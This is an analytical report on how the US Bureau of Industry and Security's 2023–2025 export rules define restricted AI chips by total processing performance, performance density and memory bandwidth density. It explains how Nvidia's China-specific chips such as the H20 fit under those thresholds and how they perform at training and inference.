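The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth test because it decided that slower links had not made Nvidia's chips for China much worse at training AI. In the rule it released on October 17, 2023, BIS (2023) wrote that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled chips. Without the bandwidth test, the easiest way around the rule would have been to sell China more chips, each just under the arithmetic threshold. To prevent that, BIS added a test of performance density, which is a chip's arithmetic score divided by the area of its silicon.

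### BIS's case against the bandwidth test

BIS did not name the chips it considered nearly comparable, but CSET notes that Nvidia had designed the China versions of its chips around the bandwidth parameter. BIS published no benchmark to support its claim, which it credited to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. The claim is consistent with Rao's estimate that the H800's links would slow training by 10 to 30%, and with DeepSeek's later success with V3.

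The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the change to public comments, recent technological developments and a review of the first rule's effect on national security in its press release of the same day, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Officials gave a more direct reason at a public briefing on November 6: they had found that interconnect bandwidth was not the best way to gauge a chip's AI capacity, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *U.S. Clarifies and Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023).

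A cap on the speed of one chip's links does not limit how many chips a buyer connects. At the briefing, Kendler said that the controls focused on individual chips, but that developers could also reach the capabilities BIS worried about "by networking many such chips together", according to the edited text of her remarks in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

### Why not just lower the arithmetic threshold?

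If BIS had removed the bandwidth condition and changed nothing else, the A800 and H800 would have needed licenses because both score more than 4,800. But a designer could have divided the H100, which scores 15,824 and has 814 square millimeters of silicon, into four chips of about 204 square millimeters that each scored 3,956. Together they would have matched the H100's arithmetic performance, and none would have needed a license.

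A density limit blocks this because dividing a chip into four divides its score and its area equally. The H100 has a density of 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4, and so does each quarter of it. A&O Shearman explains the same idea in terms of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,000 square millimeters. If all of it were usable, a wafer of H100s would hold about 1.4 million points of arithmetic score, regardless of how the designer divided it into chips. A wafer of chips with a density of 3.2 would hold about 220,000.

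BIS could have blocked the smaller chips more simply by lowering the arithmetic threshold to 1,600. CSET thinks officials probably wanted a threshold that low for data-center chips, but that on its own it would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control.

Nvidia's V100, a data-center chip from 2017, scores 2,000 on a die of 815 square millimeters, for a density of 2.5. Its L4, from 2023, scores 1,940 on 294 square millimeters, for a density of 6.6. A test of arithmetic alone would treat them almost identically, but under the 2023 rule only the L4 needed a license for China. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations into the same area and usually use less energy per operation.

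A designer could still divide the H100 into chips that each score below 1,600, where density no longer matters, but that would take ten chips instead of four. The ten chips also could not share a circuit board because, as CSET points out, exporters must add up the scores of all the chips on a board.

### How to calculate TPP

Commenters on the 2022 rule had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous. It worked with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee on a replacement, total processing performance:

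TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates, or multiply-and-add steps, a chip can do per second. The formula doubles this number because datasheets count each step as two operations, so an exporter can usually just multiply the datasheet's TOPS or TFLOPS figure by the bit length. The A100 does 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its usual score under the 2022 rule.

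The rule now defines bit length as the length of the longest input to the multiplication. The length of the running total no longer matters, which rules out the literal reading of the 2022 definition that doubled the A100's score. The rule also makes operations clearer to count, so a unit that multiplies four signals by four weights now counts as eight operations, instead of seven or 15.

As before, the exporter uses the highest claimed speed with dense matrices and the bit length that gives the highest score. The exporter then adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip.

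This formula replaced the 2022 rule's four arithmetic routes, including the one for analog circuits. The new entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", so it appears not to cover purely analog AI chips.

### Which silicon counts towards density?

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip may contain several. In a non-planar transistor, current flows through a raised channel, often shaped like a fin, rather than a flat one at the surface of the silicon. The raised channel gives the transistor better control over the current and lets manufacturers make it smaller. Manufacturers typically use non-planar transistors in processes labeled 16 nanometers or below, including those used for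 all recent AI chips.

Each such die counts in full, including its caches, which are small, fast memories built into the die. Separate memory stacks do not count. CSET attributes both clarifications to Kendler's November briefing. Logic dies made with older, planar processes do not count either.

A chip with a TPP of 4,000, two modern logic dies of 400 square millimeters each, and six HBM stacks of 110 square millimeters each has a performance density of 4,000 ÷ 800 = 5.0, because only the logic dies count toward the area. If the memory counted too, the area would be 1,460 square millimeters and the density only 2.7, so designers could lower a chip's density by adding memory. Excluding the stacks prevents this. It also lets designers add more or faster memory without changing TPP or performance density.

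A chip's area can be harder to find than its TPP because manufacturers do not always publish it. CSET analyzed more than 100 chips and could not calculate the density of some of them for this reason. Factories that make chips for other companies know the area, but CSET notes that they lack the technology to screen a customer's design files for TPP and density. BIS gave them a rougher warning sign to look for, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A factory that sees this combination in an order from China has to check whether the chip needs a license.

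### The two tiers for data-center chips

The 2023 rule has two tiers. BIS put what it called the most powerful data-center chips in paragraph 3A090.a. In 3A090.b it put weaker chips that a developer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. These are the tests for chips designed or marketed for data centers:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
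|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |

Paragraph b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, but 3A090.a already covers any chip that reaches 4,800. Paragraph b.2 therefore adds to b.1 only chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but less than 2,400.

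A chip that needed neither a license nor a notification had to combine a low TPP with a large area. Turning the density limits around gives the minimum area:

| TPP | Die area needed to stay outside 3A090 | At the bottom of the range | At the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any | – | – |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | More than TPP ÷ 3.2 | 500 mm² | 750 mm² |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | More than TPP ÷ 1.6 | 1,500 mm² | 3,000 mm² |
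| 4,800 or more | No area is large enough | – | – |

The minimum area doubles at a TPP of 2,400, from 750 to 1,500 square millimeters. Standard machines for printing circuits with light can expose only about 858 square millimeters at once, so a chip with a single die can stay outside 3A090 up to a TPP of just under 2,400 but no higher. To reach almost 4,800, a designer would need at least four dies of nearly the maximum size. That would be expensive, and the chip would still have less than a third of an H100's TPP.

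To make a chip with a TPP below 2,400 and a low performance density, a designer can disable some of the arithmetic units on an existing chip instead of creating a new, sparsely filled die. This lowers the chip's TPP but leaves its area the same. A China-specific version of a large chip can therefore have a low density even though its manufacturing process is as advanced as the original's. Nvidia's next three chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, all stayed outside both tiers.

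The rule made combining chips expensive but not impossible. Seven chips with a TPP of just under 2,400 have slightly more processing power than one H100. The H100's performance density is 19.4, so chips with a density just under 3.2 need about six times as much silicon for the same processing power. The buyer also has to pay for more boards, power and networking. But the designer could give these chips links and memory of any speed, since BIS had removed its limit on link speed and never set one on memory speed.

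### Where did 5.92 come from?

BIS did not explain the figure. In the part of the preamble about 3A090, it only states the thresholds and gives no reason for 1.6 or 3.2 either.

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is again the most likely source. Its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04, 2% above the density threshold, and its TPP is 4% above the TPP threshold. BIS seems to have set both limits slightly below the A100's values. The choice has some logic, since chips that do at least as much arithmetic per square millimeter as the A100 would then need a license even when they are much smaller. But BIS published no estimate linking a density of 5.92 to training cost or military use.

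Because the density threshold is 5.92, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 falls below it if its die is larger than 811 square millimeters. The A100 and H100 dies are both larger than that. An A100 with 4% less arithmetic performance would have a density of 5.81, and an H100 with 70% less would have a density of 5.90. Either would have fallen into 3A090.b, even with its NVLink at full speed, and the exporter would only have had to notify BIS. A threshold of 5.8 would have put both in 3A090.a. The gap was probably not serious, because BIS could respond to a notification by requiring a license.

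### Gaming chips and the data-center test

BIS created a problem with gaming cards when it removed the bandwidth condition, because their slow links had kept them outside the 2022 rule. These cards use modern manufacturing processes and have high densities, so many mid-range cards would have needed the same license as a data-center chip under the new rule. For example, the RTX 4070 uses the same die design as the L4 and has a TPP of about 1,860 and a density of 6.3.

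BIS therefore added a third criterion, whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". If it is not, density does not matter:

- With a TPP below 4,800, the chip is outside 3A090 altogether.
- With a TPP of 4,800 or more, it is in 3A090.a, but the exporter can use the notification procedure instead of applying for a license.

JD Supra's *Closing the Loopholes*, another legal summary of the November briefing, reports that this difference was intentional. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to keep the lower thresholds from covering more consumer chips as those chips improved.

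This criterion is less precise than the others. Kendler said manufacturers would generally know whether they had designed or marketed a chip for data centers, and that an exporter who was unsure could ask BIS to classify it. Even if a manufacturer did not advertise a chip for data centers, BIS could still conclude from its technical features that it was designed for them. CSET gives a socket for high-bandwidth connections as an example of such a feature, so interconnect could still affect a chip's classification. BIS was not satisfied with the wording and asked for comments on how to define these chips more specifically.

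### The chips under the new rule

The scores and densities below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds and the known die areas. The A800 and H800 use the same dies as the A100 and H100.

| Chip | For data centers? | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Yes | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License (3A090.a) |
| H800 | Yes | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | License (3A090.a) |
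| L4 | Yes | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | License (3A090.a) |
| L40 | Yes | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | Notification (3A090.b) |
| V100 | Yes | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | None under 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | No | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Notification (3A090.a) |
| RTX 4090D | No | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | None under 3A090 |

The A800 and H800 each meet both tests in 3A090.a, and their slower links no longer exempt them. Nvidia would have had to cut the H800's computing performance by 85% to get it below a TPP of 2,400 and so outside both tiers.

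The RTX 4090 was the fastest gaming card of its generation. It does 661 TFLOPS at 8 bits without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 5,285, or 10% above the threshold. Nvidia responded by launching the RTX 4090D in China in December 2023. The new card has 14,592 of Nvidia's basic processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090, and its 8-bit speed of about 588 TFLOPS gives a TPP 2% below the threshold. It has the same 24 gigabytes of memory as the RTX 4090 and the same memory bandwidth of about 1,000 GB/s.

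Nvidia designed the 4090D to comply with the export rules, as it had the A800, but this time it reduced processing performance instead of interconnect bandwidth. The cut was small because the chip had to meet only one limit. If BIS had treated it as a data-center chip, its performance density of 7.7 would have put it in 3A090.a.

The data-center test could also restrict a slower chip more tightly than a faster one. The L40 and the RTX 4090D use the same die design, and the 4090D has over 60% more arithmetic throughput. Yet exporters had to notify BIS before shipping an L40 to China and could ship a 4090D without doing so. CSET attributes the lighter treatment of gaming chips to the difficulty of using them in data centers to train large AI systems. The RTX 4090 and 4090D lack NVLink, which makes them poorly suited to tensor parallelism. They are more useful for jobs that fit on one card or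 need little communication between cards, and the rule did not limit how many of them a Chinese company could buy.

### License Exception NAC

The notification procedure is called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, or NAC. It applies to data-center chips in 3A090.b and gaming chips in 3A090.a. To ship one to China, an exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS through its online system. BIS then reviews the notification with other agencies for up to 25 calendar days. If they do not object, the exporter receives a confirmation number to enter in the export filing; otherwise, the exporter has to apply for a license.

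The exporter cannot use NAC for a military buyer or purpose, or to bypass most other restrictions on a customer, such as being on the Entity List. CSET calls the procedure an expedited license and notes that the standard for reviewing notifications was unknown. BIS estimated that it would receive 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 license applications from the rule's changes.

In its April 2024 corrections, BIS changed the notification procedure but not the formulas for TPP and performance density. Exporters now had to state both figures in the notification and attach a datasheet or other document showing how the manufacturer had designed and marketed the chip. BIS also confirmed that one notification could cover several shipments of the same item to the same customer, up to a stated quantity and value.

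In 2023, CSET gave the example of shipping an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam, which then required no license. BIS later wrote that exports to companies headquartered in China also required notification, wherever the companies were located. It presented this as a clarification. Exports to other customers in countries such as Vietnam fell under a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which did not require notification.

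BIS also relaxed its review of some license applications under its end-use controls, which depend on who will use an item and for what. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for gaming chips and chips in 3A090.b because it considered them "less sensitive".

### Did BIS remove the bandwidth test or keep it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave conflicting accounts of whether the October 2023 rule kept interconnect bandwidth as a parameter. In its press release, BIS said the rule "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter for identifying restricted chips". But when a commenter asked for a definition of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the 2022 rule's term for interconnect bandwidth, BIS replied in the new rule's preamble that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090".

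The press release is right. Paragraphs a and b of the final 3A090 text contain no transfer rate test, and the technical notes do not mention one. The reply in the preamble is most likely left over from an earlier draft. BIS made at least one other mistake of this kind, explaining in April 2024 that it had deleted a Note 4 from the entry before publication but forgotten to remove the references to it.

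The lower tier, 3A991.p, still has a transfer-rate test with the same 150 GB/s threshold, but chips in that tier do not normally need a license for China. The commenter did not get a definition for this test either.

BIS was still interested in communication between chips. In the same rule, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the size of the clusters in which a chip works, and it suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware from 3A090. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely within a set but could send or receive no more than 1 GB/s across the set's boundary. The chips would identify each other with cryptographic signatures, using keys stored in tamperproof hardware. For comparison, each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had its own network card that could send 50 GB/s. Unlike the 2022 limit on each chip's links, a limit like this would make it impractical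 to join many sets for a large training run, while still allowing small and medium ones.

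## How did the H20 stay under the arithmetic limits and keep its memory bandwidth?

Nvidia based the H20 on the same die design as the H100 but cut the H20's 16-bit arithmetic speed by 85%, which brought it just under the 2023 thresholds. Those thresholds did not apply to memory or links between chips, so the H20 has slightly more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100, and the same NVLink speed. This made the H20 poor for training large models but good for decode, the stage in which a model generates its answer token by token.

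Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, by November 9, 2023, about three weeks after BIS released the rule. They had thought the rule closed every conceivable loophole, but they described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

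### Three chips just under three limits

A single-die data-center chip needed neither a license nor a notification for China if its TPP was below 1,600, or if its TPP was below 2,400 and its performance density was below 3.2. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the specifications of Nvidia's three chips. Each was just under a different limit:

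| Chip | Die design shared with | 16-bit TFLOPS | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Nearest limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | H100 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | L40 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | L4 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The H20 scores 2,368 in each of its main matrix formats (148 × 16, 296 × 8 and 74 × 32).

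Die size determined which limit constrained each chip. The H20's die is so large that its density would reach 3.2 only at a TPP of 2,605, so it would hit the TPP limit of 2,400 first. The L20's smaller die reaches that density at a TPP of 1,949, before it hits the TPP limit. The L2's die would have a density of 5.4 at a TPP of 1,600, so Nvidia had to keep that chip's TPP below 1,600, where the density limits do not apply.

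If Nvidia had been willing to notify BIS first, it could have gone slightly over any of these limits, or sold an H100 with its TPP cut to just under 4,800, which is twice the H20's arithmetic speed. It presumably gave up the extra speed to avoid the risk that BIS would demand a license. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, rejected press reports that Nvidia was trying to get around the rules, arguing that the company had too much to lose and had designed its chips to comply.

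### More memory than the H100

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives nearly the same H100 figures as the specifications used earlier. Compared with them, the H20 looks like this:

| | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, dense (TFLOPS) | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, dense (TFLOPS) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| 64-bit arithmetic, maximum (TFLOPS) | 1 | 67 | 1.5% |
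| Memory size (GB) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 119% |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Operations per byte at 16 bits | 37 | 295 | 13% |

The extra memory probably comes from one more HBM stack. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, counts five stacks on the H100, which works out to 16 GB and 670 GB/s each. Six would provide 96 GB and 4,020 GB/s, almost exactly the H20's figures. Adding a stack would not change the chip's TPP or performance density.

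The H20's links are also more than twice as fast as the H800's 400 GB/s, because BIS had dropped the bandwidth test. The 2023 rule therefore reduced the arithmetic speed of the best chip Chinese companies could buy without a license, but allowed it faster links.

The last row of the table divides arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth, which gives 148 ÷ 4.0 = 37 operations per byte for the H20 and 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295 for the H100. At 8 bits, both figures double, to 74 and 591. Decode for a single user needs only about two operations per byte at 8 bits, so it leaves more than 99% of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle. Most of the capacity Nvidia removed from the H20 would therefore have gone unused in this kind of work.

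### Token speeds for a 70-billion-parameter model

A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits takes up 70 GB and fits on either chip. In decode for one user, memory bandwidth sets the maximum speed:

- H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens per second

In prefill, arithmetic speed sets the maximum, and each prompt token takes about 140 billion operations, or two per weight:

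- H20: 296 trillion ÷ 140 billion = 2,100 tokens per second
- H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ 140 billion = 14,100 tokens per second

The H20 is slower than the H100 on some tasks and faster on others. Reading a 50,000-token document and writing a 500-token summary takes at least 32 seconds on the H20 and 14 on the H100. Answering a 500-token question after 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 350 seconds on the H20 and 418 on the H100.

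Real decode speeds are lower than these maximums. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights, serving one user at a time, and found that the H100 reached only 27% of its maximum memory bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached about 81%. The H100 reads the weights of such a small model in about 5 milliseconds, so other delays take up much of the time per token. Those delays should matter less with 70 billion weights, but they probably still make the H20's real lead smaller than 19%.

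### How larger batches favor the H100

Answering several users at once raises a chip's total output until its arithmetic units are fully busy. At 8-bit precision, the chip does two operations per user with each byte of weights it reads. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units are fully busy at 74 ÷ 2 = 37 users. The H100 reaches that point at about 295 users.

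| Users at once | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 914 | 766 |
| 37 | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 2,100 | 6,100 |
| 295 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

The H20's total output stops rising at 37 users, so adding more slows it down for each of them. The H100 overtakes it at 45 users.

The table leaves out the time spent reading each conversation's stored record, called the KV cache. In a model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. This extra reading helps the H20. If every conversation is 4,000 tokens long, the H100 overtakes the H20 only at about 67 users. Once conversations exceed about 12,000 tokens, the H100 takes longer to read each user's cache than the H20 takes to do that user's arithmetic, so the H20 stays ahead with any number of users. Reasoning models produce many conversations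 this long because they can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

The records also have to fit in memory. After loading the weights, the H20 has 26 GB left, enough for about 159,000 tokens of conversation, and the H100 has 10 GB, enough for about 61,000. Operators can make more room by spreading the model over several chips.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert handles only a small part of the batch, so the chip needs many more users to keep its arithmetic units busy. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company StepFun, calculates the required batch size by dividing the usual batch size by the share of experts that each token uses. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses nine of about 256, the H20 would need about 1,050 users to reach its arithmetic limit in the experts, and the H800 about 8,400. The H20 therefore has an advantage across a wider range of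 batch sizes.

DeepSeek's version of attention, the part of the model that uses earlier text in the conversation, compresses the stored record of that text, so the chip reads less but does more arithmetic on each byte. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* puts this at 512 operations per byte at 8 bits, compared with 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The H20 can do only 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so arithmetic limits its speed on DeepSeek's attention even with one user.

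The same paper estimated the cost of decode with 8,000-token contexts, using rents of $0.80 an hour for the H20 and $2 for the H800. Adding its figures for attention and the rest of the model gives these costs per million tokens:

| Model | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | $0.075 | $0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.164 | $0.068 |

If both chips run at their theoretical maximums, the H20 roughly halves the cost of running Qwen3 but more than doubles the cost of running DeepSeek-V3.

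Developers can also adapt a model to the chip, as DeepSeek did for the H800. In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) converted DeepSeek-V3.1 so that it could use a form of attention with fewer operations per byte. On eight H20-3e chips, a later version of the H20 with 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, this raised output by 22 to 35% at the same batch sizes. The converted model did almost as well as the original on eight tasks but was noticeably worse at predicting text.

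### Measured inference speeds

The best-known claim about the H20, that it runs language models over 20% faster than the H100, comes from a 2023 article by Patel and colleagues, published before mass production began. The figure is close to the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth, so it may have been calculated rather than measured. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* limits the claim to small batches, reporting 20% higher peak output and 25% less time between tokens. The extra bandwidth alone would reduce that time by only 16%.

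Large-scale tests with DeepSeek's models give a very different result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how the Chinese payments company Ant Group runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture, on H100s. Both used prompts of about 4,000 tokens:

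| Tokens per second, per server of eight chips | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 16,500 | 50,302 |
| Decode | 5,700 | 17,373 |

The H100 was about three times as fast in both stages, but the comparison was not controlled. The H20 decode test used 16 chips and kept the time per token under 70 milliseconds, while the H100 test used 72 chips and simulated multi-token prediction (drafting several tokens at a time) instead of running it. These differences alone can't explain a threefold gap, and the gap fits the calculation that large batches and DeepSeek's attention favor the H100.

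In prefill, the H20 did better than its arithmetic speed, 15% of the H100's, would suggest. The H20s ran at about 52% of their maximum 8-bit speed and the H100s at about 24%, counting two operations for each of the 37 billion weights used per token. A slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data, so it can run closer to its maximum.

Ant Group's results also show the H20 reaching its arithmetic limit. Each chip produced 423 tokens per second with 12 users, 675 with 32 and 714 with 48. Quadrupling the number of users raised total output by only 69%, although the company used slightly different drafting settings for the 12-user batch. Zhang and colleagues confirm that arithmetic limits the chip at large batch sizes.

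At the rental prices in StepFun's paper, an H20 costs 40% as much per hour as an H800. If an H100 cost the same as an H800, decode in these tests would have been about 20% more expensive per token on the H20 than on the H100, a modest extra cost for a buyer who could not legally get an H100.

When serving only one user, the H20 does well even against much newer chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) measured up to 271 tokens per second on a server with eight 141 GB H20s. The highest reported speed on Nvidia's B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, 1.42 times as fast. In the formats used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. LMSYS chose the single-user setup for speed and recommends a slower one for serving long conversations to several users. It also notes that H20s were still widely deployed in August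 2026.

### Training on H20s

Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, so it takes many more H20s than H800s. Matching the 16-bit arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, which would cost roughly $164 million at the average price of $12,000 per chip that IFP uses. The buyer would also have to connect and power almost seven times as many chips.

H20s may partly make up for their low maximum arithmetic speed by running closer to it. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), a paper by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, describes training the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B on 32 chips of each of several types, including the H20, A100 and H800. Training used a smaller share of the maximum arithmetic speed on faster chips, because memory bandwidth had not grown as much as arithmetic speed.

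That advantage does not make up for the H20's slower arithmetic. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) found that five H20s trained more slowly than one H800. It presents five H20s as equal to one H800 in theory, but by the published specifications it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H800's arithmetic speed, so the result is not surprising.

Tencent may nevertheless have trained a large model on H20s. Gupta (2024) points out that Tencent reported doing so in its notes for Hunyuan-Large. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025, calls this likely but notes that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. IFP calculates that full training would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s, and infers that Tencent probably used more.

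IFP chose 2,700 because it considers that many H20s enough to reach BIS's 32-bit supercomputer threshold of 200 petaflops. It counts each H20 at 74 TFLOPS, the chip's speed in a matrix format that takes up 32 bits but keeps less precision. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 TFLOPS, reaching the threshold would take about 4,500 chips, and Tencent could have finished in roughly two to five months without crossing it. So whether Tencent broke the supercomputer rule depends partly on which speed counts.

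H20s have a clearer role in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is mostly decode, while adjusting the weights is ordinary training. *AReaL-Hex* found that the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 for writing the attempts, and the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient for training. *RollArt* (2025) describes the same division of labor as typical of systems that separate the two stages. A company that had bought H800s before the 2023 rule could therefore use them more efficiently by adding H20s to write the attempts.

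### How many H20s did Nvidia sell?

*The H20 Problem* estimates that Nvidia produced at least one million H20s in 2024 and that about one million were in China by April 2025. These figures come from outside analysts because Nvidia did not publish unit sales. At $12,000 each, a million chips would have brought in $12 billion.

The figure is plausible given Nvidia's revenue. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 came from China. That is about $17 billion of the company's $130.5 billion in revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2025, a total that also includes gaming cards and other products.

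Chinese companies bought many H20s although they could choose other chips, which is evidence that the H20 was useful to them. In *MegaScale-Infer*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared chip prices and specifications for ByteDance's inference systems. For the same price, the H20 offered 3.4 times the memory bandwidth of the H800 but only 43% of its arithmetic speed, and 2.5 times the bandwidth of the A800 but only 58% of its arithmetic speed. They used H20s for attention and L40S chips, which have more arithmetic speed for their price, for the experts in mixture-of-experts models.

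### Was the H20 a weak chip?

IFP argues that reasoning models made the H20 a serious gap in the controls. When BIS set its thresholds, running finished models, or inference, contributed little to developing new ones. By 2025, developers were using inference for reinforcement learning and to generate training data, and models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gave better answers when they reasoned for longer. On this view, a chip that is good at decode helps a company both build and serve advanced models. ChinaTalk made a similar case for banning the chip.

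Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump that the H20 was inferior to the company's best processors, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. He also argued that the bans kept American companies out of an important market and helped their Chinese competitors. The article's editors welcomed the government's July 2025 decision to allow sales again and thought the restrictions had so far been largely ineffective.

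The technical argument that the H20 is weak is based on its arithmetic speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* noted that the A30, an older and cheaper Nvidia chip, was faster at both 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. That comparison is fair for training and scientific simulation but of little use for judging decode performance.

Several published comparisons with the H100 are also wrong or misleading. Tom's Hardware doubled the gap by comparing the H20's dense 16-bit speed with the H100's speed with sparsity. Two others understate the gap. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* gives the H20 28% less processing power than the H100, and Gupta gives it three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is actually 85% lower.

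For Chinese buyers, the more relevant comparison was with domestic chips. StepFun's paper lists a version of Huawei's Ascend 910B with 280 TFLOPS at 16 bits, almost twice the H20's speed, but only 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 40% of the H20's. IFP cites reports that the newer 910C reached about 60% of the H100's inference performance, but doubts that Huawei could make enough of them. The H20 therefore supplied the memory bandwidth that Chinese chips lacked most. This supports Huang's claim that the H20 could hold back Chinese competitors, but weakens the argument that it added little to what China already had.

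IFP has the stronger case on inference, though its claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 is too general. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. At the speeds Ant Group and LMSYS measured with DeepSeek's models, they would equal about 330,000 H100s.

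## What did the rules of December 2024 and January 2025 add on memory and transistor counts?

In December 2024 BIS set its first limit on memory bandwidth, but applied it only to memory shipped separately from a processor. Memory makers now needed a license to send HBM to China, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 there with fast HBM attached. In January 2025 BIS required chip factories to treat every advanced processor as a restricted AI chip unless a trusted company vouched for it, for example by confirming that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

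### A limit on bandwidth per square millimeter

The memory limit is in paragraph 3A090.c, which BIS added in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It covers memory that exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter on this measure:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

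If the stack sits inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth and area of the whole package. Adding layers to an HBM stack does not increase its area, so a taller stack with the same bandwidth has the same bandwidth density. The rule therefore does not limit how much data the stack can hold. The limit also applies to fast memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by designing its own variant.

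BIS argued that a faster processor needs faster memory to use its full speed. It called HBM critical to both training and inference at scale, whereas in 2023 it had justified the new chip thresholds by training capability alone. More immediately, BIS wanted to slow production of China's own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. It could require an export license for that memory, but not for Chinese chips sold within China, because they never cross a border.

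BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth because chip designers could have gotten around a bandwidth cap by using more, smaller stacks. Under a cap of 300 GB/s per stack, for example, three stacks of 273 GB/s could have replaced one of 819 GB/s. Dividing a stack this way doesn't change its bandwidth density, just as dividing a processor doesn't change its performance density.

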